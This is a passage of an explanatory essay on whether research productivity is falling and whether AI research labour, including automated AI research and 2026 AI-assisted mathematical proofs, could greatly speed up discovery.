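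Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark. In an OECD example, corn research held up well when judged by absolute gains. American corn yields rose from roughly 100 bushels an acre in 1980 to 150 in 2008, by a fairly regular 1.5 bushels a year, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. In the equation, this means φ is 0 and β is 1. This result depends on counting all agricultural research. Bloom and colleagues counted only research on seeds, which rose between sixfold and 24-fold from 1969 to 2009, depending on the crop, according to the magazine Asterisk.

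The choice of standard matters less for the whole economy. If Philippon is right that TFP has risen in equal steps since about 1930, a step of the same size now takes 23 times as much effort. Crowding could explain part of this, but even with λ at 0.75, 23 times the effort should have made the steps about ten times as large. Something else must have made research less productive or kept its results out of the TFP figures.

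### Easy discoveries first

If researchers take the easiest problems first, φ is low or negative. The antibiotics found in soil fit this explanation well, but other fields may not run out in the same way. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* compares ideas to oil. People have worried since the middle of the twentieth century that better technology would stop making up for shrinking reserves, and the article points out that this has never happened. The comparison shows that output can rise for a long time while easy finds run out. Oil companies had to invent ways of drilling in deep water and fracturing rock to keep up, however, so it doesn't show that depletion is harmless. How much is left to find is also a separate question from how quickly discoveries have become harder to make so far.

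### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Benjamin Jones, 2009) explains how discoveries could become harder to make even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever. Newcomers have to learn what their predecessors found before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams.

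All three changes appear in American patent records. Inventors' average age at first patent rose by 0.6 to 0.7 years per decade. Teams grew by about 17 per cent per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields. In other work, Jones found that the average age at which Nobel prizewinners and great inventors made their main achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

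Later starts alone cannot account for much of the decline. Someone who begins at 31 instead of 25 and retires at 65 has 34 productive years instead of 40, a loss of 15 per cent. Most of the burden would have to come from specialisation. A chemist who needs a statistician, a programmer and a biologist to test an idea may never try it. The full effect is hard to estimate because nobody counts the experiments that people do not attempt.

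### Less able researchers on average

Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that as American science expanded, the average ability of researchers fell because the people it added were less able than those already there. They estimate that the average fell by 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021, or by 37.6 per cent if measured from 1970.

Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability mainly from pay. Researchers' earnings became more unequal as their numbers grew, as one would expect if newcomers were less able than existing researchers. Between 2010 and 2015, those who left research also had lower earnings than those who stayed. If the leavers are mostly people who only slightly preferred research to other work, the last people to enter are less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu used a model of how people choose their education and careers to estimate how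 far average ability fell. Almost all of the estimated fall comes from the expansion of college education, and the share of graduates who become researchers went down.

Pay is an imperfect guide to research ability, since it also reflects bargaining and fashion, but two other kinds of evidence support the estimate. American scientists and engineers scored lower on an aptitude test in a survey of young people begun in 1997 than in a similar one begun in 1979, while other workers' scores did not fall in this way. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received over 40 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that this may be because the newer inventors had less experience.

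A fall in average ability means S has grown less than it seems. If effort measured by spending has grown sixfold but average ability has halved, real effort has only tripled, and research productivity has fallen half as far as it appears to have. Even after this correction, a large decline remains to be explained.

The correction also improves the long-run outlook. Ability falls for this reason only while research takes a growing share of the workforce, so this part of the decline is temporary. In an earlier version, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) put the fall in ability at 49 per cent and found that removing the temporary part multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1.85. In one standard model, this adds half a percentage point a year.

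### Funding, institutions and too many papers

Research may also have become less productive because people organise it badly, which would mean a lower δ in the equation. In surveys in 2012 and 2018, American scientists with federal grants reported spending more than 40 per cent of their research time on administration and other requirements.

The kind of grant seems to matter too. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that supports people for years at a time and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter and more closely defined federal grants. The institute's scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. The institute may be good at spotting people who were about to do well, so the grants may not explain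 the whole difference. Institutions could explain a decline only if they had become worse over time, and a comparison of two kinds of grant in the same years cannot show that.

Large fields may also have the problem that nobody can read everything. Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) and found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations become more concentrated on papers that are already famous, and new work rarely joins them. They suggest that overwhelmed readers fall back on familiar papers. If so, some good ideas go unnoticed, and adding researchers makes this worse.

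### The case that ideas are no harder to find

None of these explanations is needed if the slowdown came in turning ideas into growth, not in finding them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of observing them directly. Anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weak competition, therefore looks like a failure of research.

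Fort and colleagues matched American patent records to census data on every private company with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the same contrast as Bloom and colleagues, with research spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. Asterisk reports that the rise was 50 per cent and that breakthrough patents per dollar tripled, although the ratio varies so much that it is safer to conclude only that it did not fall.

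They also compared each company with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10 per cent later obtained about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the mid-2010s the figure was 4.8 per cent. Earlier studies had found that patents per researcher were falling, partly because those studies looked at manufacturers or companies listed on the stock market. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent over the period.

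Fort and colleagues also examined whether patents are still associated with growth. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. The part of growth that patents do not explain did decline, especially after 2002.

Asterisk blames markets for that decline. It cites research that found individual companies' productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive companies gained market share. The stock market also came to value the average new patent less. Asterisk takes this as a sign that good inventions earn smaller rewards, though investors may also have thought the inventions were worth less.

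The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because they measure research productivity differently. Suppose 10 researchers start with 100 known ideas and find 10 more in a year, or one each. Later, 50 researchers start with 1,000 ideas and find 75 in a year, or one and a half each. Ideas per researcher have risen by half, as in Fort and colleagues' data. But knowledge has grown by 7.5 per cent instead of 10, with five times as many researchers, so growth per researcher has fallen by 85 per cent, as in Bloom and colleagues' data. In the equation, β is then between 0 and 1, which means that past knowledge helps researchers find new ideas, but not enough to sustain percentage growth without more researchers.

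The steady link between patents and growth has a similar limit, because it concerns percentage growth in a company's stock of patents. A 10 per cent increase takes 10 new patents for a company that has 100, but 100 for a company that has 1,000. Each patent may therefore add less than it used to, even if the link has not weakened.

Even so, the patent figures do not fit a β of 3.1. With φ at −2.1, each researcher should find far fewer ideas than a researcher did in 1977, and patents per dollar should have collapsed. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, most of the decline in Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy must occur after ideas are found, as they are turned into measured growth. This argument does not apply to Moore's law, because the number of transistors on a chip measures technical progress directly, and customers bought the chips as fast as companies improved them.

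### Do patents measure ideas?

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. The number of patents can therefore rise without better ideas, because the right has become more valuable. In 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court that made patents easier to defend, and in the 1990s courts allowed many more patents on software and business methods. Large companies also collect patents to bargain with in disputes.

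Fort and colleagues have good answers to part of this objection. Their calculations allow for changes that affect all companies in the same five-year period, such as a more lenient patent office. If companies had been filing ever more worthless patents, the link between patents and growth should also have weakened. The results for breakthrough patents are less reassuring than they look, because companies in information, management and professional services held 66 per cent of those patents by the 2010s, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the scores of software patents may be inflated.

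Fort and colleagues accept that patents cover only some ideas. The ideas that matter most for growth may be ones that nobody patents, such as a better way to run a warehouse, and those could have become harder to find. We also cannot use patents since 1977 to judge whether research was more productive in 1930.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Citations between scientific papers cover discoveries that nobody can patent. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, used them to study 45 million papers, along with 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the disruption index, starts from the observation that after a discovery replaces older work, later authors tend to cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. The index takes the papers that appear in the five years after a given paper and sorts them by what they cite:

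disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Suppose that of ten later papers, six cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references. The index is then (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. If instead one cites only the paper, five cite both and four cite only the references, the index is −0.4, which means the paper mostly strengthened interest in older work. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

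Park and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness index fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science. The average fell because the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the number of other papers grew. Many more scientists produced about as many disruptive results as before, which resembles Bloom and colleagues' finding about growth. Park and colleagues also found that scientists were drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, as one would expect from the burden of knowledge.

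*Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) attributes the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero and the index is exactly 1, the highest possible score. Such entries are more common among older papers, though most of the papers affected do contain references in the original documents.

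A few of these entries can produce a large trend. Suppose that 10 of 100 papers from 1950 have no listed references and score 1, while the rest score 0, so the average is 0.1. If only one of 100 papers from 2010 has no listed references, the average is 0.01. The average has fallen by 90 per cent, although papers with listed references score 0 in both years.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline persists without these entries. They still found a statistically significant fall in disruptiveness when they used the dataset, the version of the index and the exclusions that Holst and colleagues preferred. They also objected that their critics' dataset contained nearly three times as many papers without references as their own.

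Even if the reply is right, another problem is that reference lists have grown longer. This makes a later paper more likely to cite at least one of an earlier paper's references by chance, which raises B and R. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* that this alone pushes the index down. Park and colleagues had tried to adjust for such changes, but the dispute leaves the size of the decline very uncertain. The index is therefore much weaker evidence that discovery has become harder than the record of chips or crops is.

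### What the explanations imply for AI

AI would be most useful if the problem is a shortage of able researchers. Every copy of an AI system is as able as the first, so adding copies need not lower researchers' average ability.

AI could also relieve much of the burden of knowledge. A model has to be trained on a field only once, and every copy then has that knowledge. The same model can cover chemistry, statistics and biology, which reduces the need for teams of specialists. But the people who judge the results will still need years of education, and their task will get harder if AI moves further beyond what they know.

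AI could either reduce or worsen the problem of too many papers. It can read the papers that no scientist has time for and find the good ones that everyone overlooked, but it can also write papers faster than anyone can check them. Thousands of copies of one model may also pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ in the equation.

If discoveries became harder simply because the easy ones were made first, β determines how much extra effort is needed to compensate. A β of 3.1 requires far more effort than a β below 1, so the argument over patents matters for forecasts of AI as well as for history.

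Fort and colleagues mention recent papers in which research labour and equipment complement each other, so a shortage of equipment makes ideas harder to find. Cheap labour would not fix that shortage or badly designed grants, though AI could take over much of the paperwork.

Extra research labour would help least if the main problem is how companies use ideas. Asterisk gives the example of farmers who do not buy better seeds because they have not heard of them or think them too risky. Yields then stagnate however good the research is, and using AI to design more varieties would not help unless farmers planted them.

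## The argument that AI makes research abundant

Enough extra research effort could make up for whatever made problems harder. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the research effort of AI systems could grow about 25-fold each year.

### Where the 25 comes from

The computing power AI companies have for running models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year. If both trends continue, companies can run 25 times (2.5 × 10) as many copies of such a model every year.

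The estimate of a tenfold fall in cost is based partly on prices. In late 2022 GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words). By early 2025 a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, or 1/500 as much. The estimate is also based on trends in training. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these had the same effect as increasing the computing power more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that each doubling of this combined figure roughly halves the cost of running an equally good model.

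The price comparison is weaker evidence than the training figures. A cheap model that matches GPT-3.5 on one test may not match it on other tasks, and GPT-3.5 could not do research. The cost of research ability might fall more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions.

If AI research effort grows 25-fold each year, it adds little at first but can soon exceed human effort. Suppose AI systems do the work of 100,000 good researchers, while the world has about ten million human researchers. At that rate, the systems would do the work of 2.5 million researchers after one year and 62.5 million after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI effort will probably equal human effort within two decades and could do so within a few years.

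In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing once AI research effort equals human effort. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year, and computing power for running models doubles each year. AI effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI systems improve their own software, and the 25-fold annual growth lasts all ten years. Such a feedback loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's efficiency. Otherwise, each improvement is smaller than the last and progress slows. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

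### How much effort a century in a decade would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both kinds of diminishing returns in Jones's equation, the growing difficulty of finding ideas (β) and crowding (λ). To see how much these matter, suppose research effort now grows by 4 per cent a year, just enough to keep technology improving at a steady rate. The aim is for technology to improve ten times as fast for ten years.

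If λ is 1, a tenfold rise in effort immediately makes progress ten times as fast. But knowledge then accumulates ten times as fast, so ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. To maintain the faster pace, effort must grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. Over ten years, with continuous compounding, that growth multiplies effort by e^4, or about 55. Combined with the initial tenfold rise, this brings effort to about 550 times today's level.

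The 55 is the amount by which effort would have had to grow anyway over a century at the old pace. AI has to supply that increase in a tenth of the time, and another tenfold on top for the speed. If researchers duplicate each other's work, the tenfold speed costs more:

effort after ten years ÷ effort today = 10^(1/λ) × e^(0.04 × 100)

| λ | Immediate jump in effort | Growth in effort after that | Effort after ten years |
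|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 40% a year | About 550 times |
| 0.75 | 22 times | 40% a year | About 1,200 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 40% a year | About 5,500 times |

If effort instead rose smoothly, without the initial jump, it would have to end at a higher level, about 900 times today's if λ is 1, to make up for the slower early years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure of at least 600 times is in the same range.

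If λ is 1 and TFP normally grows by 1.25 per cent a year, the example implies a β of about 3.2, close to the value from Bloom and colleagues' data. If Fort and colleagues are right that ideas have hardly become harder to find, β may be below 1. A century's worth of ideas in a decade would then take less than 35 times today's effort, although something else would be holding back growth.

AI effort in the conservative scenario far exceeds any of these requirements. At fivefold growth a year, a 550-fold increase takes about four years and a 5,500-fold increase just over five. With the full ten-million-fold increase, the equation gives about 310 years of progress in the decade if λ is 1, and about 220 if λ is 0.5. So the forecast could hold even with large errors in the growth rates, provided that AI effort can take the place of human effort.

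The equation's only input is research effort, so it leaves out laboratories, materials and waiting time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for these by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, but extra thinking helps only where it can replace the missing input. The equation also assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find at a constant rate and never run out. Because the example measures progress by TFP, a century of progress in ten years would also require companies and households to adopt inventions ten times as fast.

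### Talent, numbers and population

Amodei reached a similar forecast for biology without an equation. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give researchers a new tool or technique. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, for example, but took about 25 more years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that talent is scarce, and that millions of AI systems abler than Nobel prizewinners could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He therefore forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and often depend on the results of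 earlier ones.

Sulfanilamide and penicillin fit his account, since both lay unused for years even though people had the means to test them. But nobody knows how many other neglected ideas looked equally promising and were worthless. Some scientists may also succeed repeatedly partly because past success makes it easier to get money and good colleagues.

Smith's argument depends more on the number of AI agents than on how brilliant each one is. Even if large groups of agents work together poorly on one problem, they can still work on many different problems at once. They can also show human scientists the limits of current knowledge, which saves years of reading. Smith adds that low birth rates were already worsening the shortage of scientists.

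In Jones's equation, too, growth fades once the number of researchers stops rising. If AI systems do the research, growth in research effort depends on chips and algorithms instead of births. The economist Oded Galor is best known for a theory in which population size and education drive technical progress. His *The Third Great Transition* (2026) describes a move from "human-bound" to "autonomous" innovation.

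The argument depends on AI being autonomous, because faster progress can last only if research effort grows without more people. Suppose AI makes every scientist ten times as productive, but people still have to direct the work and the number of scientists keeps growing by 4 per cent a year. With λ at 1, progress starts at ten times the old pace but slows to 2.5 times within ten years, as ideas get harder to find. The decade would bring about 44 years of progress at the old rate, less than half of what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, and the pace would keep falling.

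### The evidence from AI research

AI research is a favourable test of whether AI can replace researchers, because its researchers understand the tools better than anyone, work almost entirely on computers and can often check a result within days. If AI cannot take over their work, it is unlikely to take over the work of chemists.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling time of seven months and thought tasks of up to a month might be three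 to six years away. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and at the present rate the horizon would reach a working month in less than a year.

The doubling time is better established than the horizons. METR estimates the human time for a task mainly from people who finished it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily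 with the logarithm of human time, so recent doublings are a better guide to progress than some of the early ones.

The more serious doubt is that the speed-up may be limited to certain kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that it is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

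OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it does not do so reliably. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks from OpenAI researchers' own work that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the work of writing code that delivers models to users.

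A success rate of 46 per cent speeds up a researcher only modestly. Suppose someone has ten tasks of three hours each and spends half an hour per task explaining it to an agent and checking the result. That takes 5 hours, and doing the 5.4 tasks that the agents fail takes another 16.2. The work therefore takes 21.2 hours instead of 30, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. If the agents never failed, the researcher would be six times as fast. Much of the gain therefore comes only as reliability approaches 100 per cent, unless people can reuse a good part of the failed attempts.

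The amount of work agents do is an even weaker measure of progress. OpenAI ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a human researcher worked, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. OpenAI itself says that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

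In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had brought "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of it. According to figures from the report cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

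In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements may be true, because AI may have helped more in the later weeks, or it may matter to the work without yet making the whole process much faster. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but frequent releases need not mean faster progress. The October finding is stronger evidence because it rests on an assessment of the whole process.

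The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The main public measure is an index of test scores, which may favour the kinds of task models are trained on.

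### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Even if the doubling at Anthropic is real, it shows how much research labour a modest speed-up can require. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the amount in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Models get better because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, so these must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase roughly four to nine times (2² to 3²). Better algorithms also get harder to find as they accumulate, so Cotra's guess, which is very uncertain,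 is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

The square root has the same effect as setting λ to 0.5, as in the last row of the table above. It applies to a field where experiments run on computers, which AI companies are buying as fast as they can. If labour can grow tenfold while progress only doubles, the growth of AI effort is a poor measure of the pace of discovery.

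Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that AI labour is so plentiful. He compared the length of task that test scores imply models can complete 80 per cent of the time with the length that agents managed at two companies. The test scores implied tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents managed and 41 times as long as those at Google. Real work is messier than a test, with vague instructions and no automatic check. But the comparison may be too harsh. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible or badly described, no worker could complete 80 per cent of them. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead.

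The evidence supports the premise for well-defined tasks with checkable answers, but not yet for a researcher's whole job. However, OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so a judgement as of October 2026 may soon be out of date.

### Would a million copies think alike?

Copies of one AI model share its blind spots, while human researchers differ in training and temperament. Suppose 100 researchers work on a problem independently and each has a 2 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. If 100 copies of a model all try the same approach, the chance stays at 2 per cent.

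Partial similarity also matters a great deal. When researchers combine their estimates of something uncertain, a standard formula gives the number of independent researchers that N similar ones are worth:

independent equivalent = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between the copies' errors, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (identical errors). If r is 0.01, 100 copies are equivalent to about 50 independent researchers, but a million copies are equivalent to only about 100. The equivalent number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, however many copies are added.

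Companies can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions, training them on different material, making their answers more random, or mixing models from several developers. Human scientists are not independent of each other either, and Chu and Evans's work suggests that large fields already concentrate on the same famous papers. Similarity also matters less if copies work on different problems, as Smith expects.

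Another reply, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that a company can use computing power to let each AI researcher think for longer, or to run fewer but more capable ones, instead of running more copies. Cotra similarly distinguishes ten people from one person who lives through ten days while everyone else lives through one. The single fast worker doesn't need to attend meetings and won't duplicate a colleague's work. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

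### Choosing what to work on

An AI system that can solve almost any problem may still be poor at choosing which problems are worth working on. Models showed signs of this weakness when they designed useless evaluations for METR. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Training partly explains the weakness, because a company can quickly reward a model for a correct proof but may need years to learn whether a research direction was valuable.

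People could keep the job of choosing problems and judging results and leave the rest to AI, but their own speed would then limit progress. If that job takes a tenth of a scientist's time and AI does everything else instantly, the scientist gets through ten times as much work, and adding more AI systems cannot increase that. As calculated above, a single tenfold gain yields about 44 years of progress in a decade, so achieving a century of progress in that time would require AI to take over much of the judging too.

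When research labour is cheap, choosing good problems matters less. Suppose an experienced scientist picks problems that work out one time in five, and an AI system picks problems that work out one time in a hundred. The AI system can match the scientist's number of successes by making 20 times as many attempts. This works well where checking an answer takes almost no time or money, but badly where each attempt requires an expensive experiment or an expert has to read 99 failures to find one success.

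MacAskill and Moorhouse also see no reason in principle why AI could not equal the best human insight. Evolution did not shape human brains for science, whereas companies can train AI specifically for it. Good judgement is therefore possible for AI, but we cannot infer from this when AI will have it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

### Limits on computing power

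AI labour is abundant only if the computers that provide it are abundant too, and at present it isn't especially cheap. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days that comes to about $550,000, which is more than most scientists earn. Customers want these computers too, so an AI company gives up revenue when it uses them for research.

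If the cost of a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, the same work will cost $240 a day after one year and $24 a day after two. Researchers may not spend less, because they will want newer and better models, but they will get far more for their money. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as electricity. Their conservative scenario assumes that this growth has ended.

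But that scenario still relies on algorithms becoming 2.5 times as efficient every year, and researchers find better algorithms partly by testing them on large computers. The reply is therefore less convincing for AI research than for a field like mathematics, because the AI copies that think of new ideas compete for chips with the experiments that test those ideas.

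## Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. An AI system solved a second in September 2026, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, and a mathematician working with AI solved a third about ten weeks later. The institute chose the problems long before today's AI existed, so forecasters can use the list as a fixed standard for judging AI's progress. By that standard, mathematics and theoretical computer science, the study of what computers can and cannot work out efficiently, have come closer than any other fields to frequent breakthroughs.

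### What AI proved in 2026

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on subjects from sphere packing to quantum games.

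The September result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The prize question was whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's system proved that it does not by showing that a fluid pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians had sometimes used awkward, artificial forces to make fluids behave oddly, Quanta Magazine explains, and the prize rules exclude those by requiring the force to be smooth. On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who relied heavily on AI, proved that this can happen with no outside force.

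*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 5 October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how long calculations must take. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The first assumption was that checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the second was that finding the shortest routes between every pair of n places takes about n³. The exponents are now 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first improvement saves about 1 per cent of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. The refutation matters because computer scientists had used both assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

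The next day OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singles out the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Another of the results, L = BPL, shows that a computer with very little memory can solve the same problems with or without random choices.

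On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that the time any method needs must also grow exponentially. OpenAI's AI found a method whose time grows more slowly. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that a Claude model had found its core on 16 October with no human input.

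On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the simplest version of the hypothesis, which is that the number of primes up to n never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of n. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by 38,263, well under the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

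Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released separate proofs that VP and VNP differ. The result concerns two formulas, the determinant and the permanent, that combine the same products of numbers from an n × n grid. The determinant subtracts half of these products, while the permanent adds them all. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only as a fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power.

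### Why it happened here first

Most sciences eventually require physical measurements. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that in mathematics and parts of computer science, the problem, the attempted solution and the decisive check can all stay inside a computer. These fields also have many precise questions. Erdős alone posed thousands, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes answers to them as AI's greatest mathematical successes as of its publication.

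The usual tool for checking proofs is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts an early success in 2021, when Lean users confirmed a complicated new proof at the request of its author, the mathematician Peter Scholze.

An AI system states a theorem in Lean, proposes an approach to proving it, and breaks the proof into smaller claims. It then writes a proof of each claim as code, and Lean checks whether every step follows from earlier ones. Suppose one claim is that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The system tries to show that if this holds for n odd numbers, it also holds for n + 1, but it mistakenly uses 2n − 1 as the next odd number instead of 2n + 1. Lean reports that it could not confirm n² + 2n − 1 = (n + 1)². The system corrects the mistake, and Lean accepts the proof. If no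 correction works, the system tries another approach.

Failed attempts therefore cost little. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to get its 372 results, so more than nine in ten attempts produced nothing that it released. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A laboratory would spend much more to run 4,000 experiments for 372 successes. Companies can also train models on the outcomes by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts.

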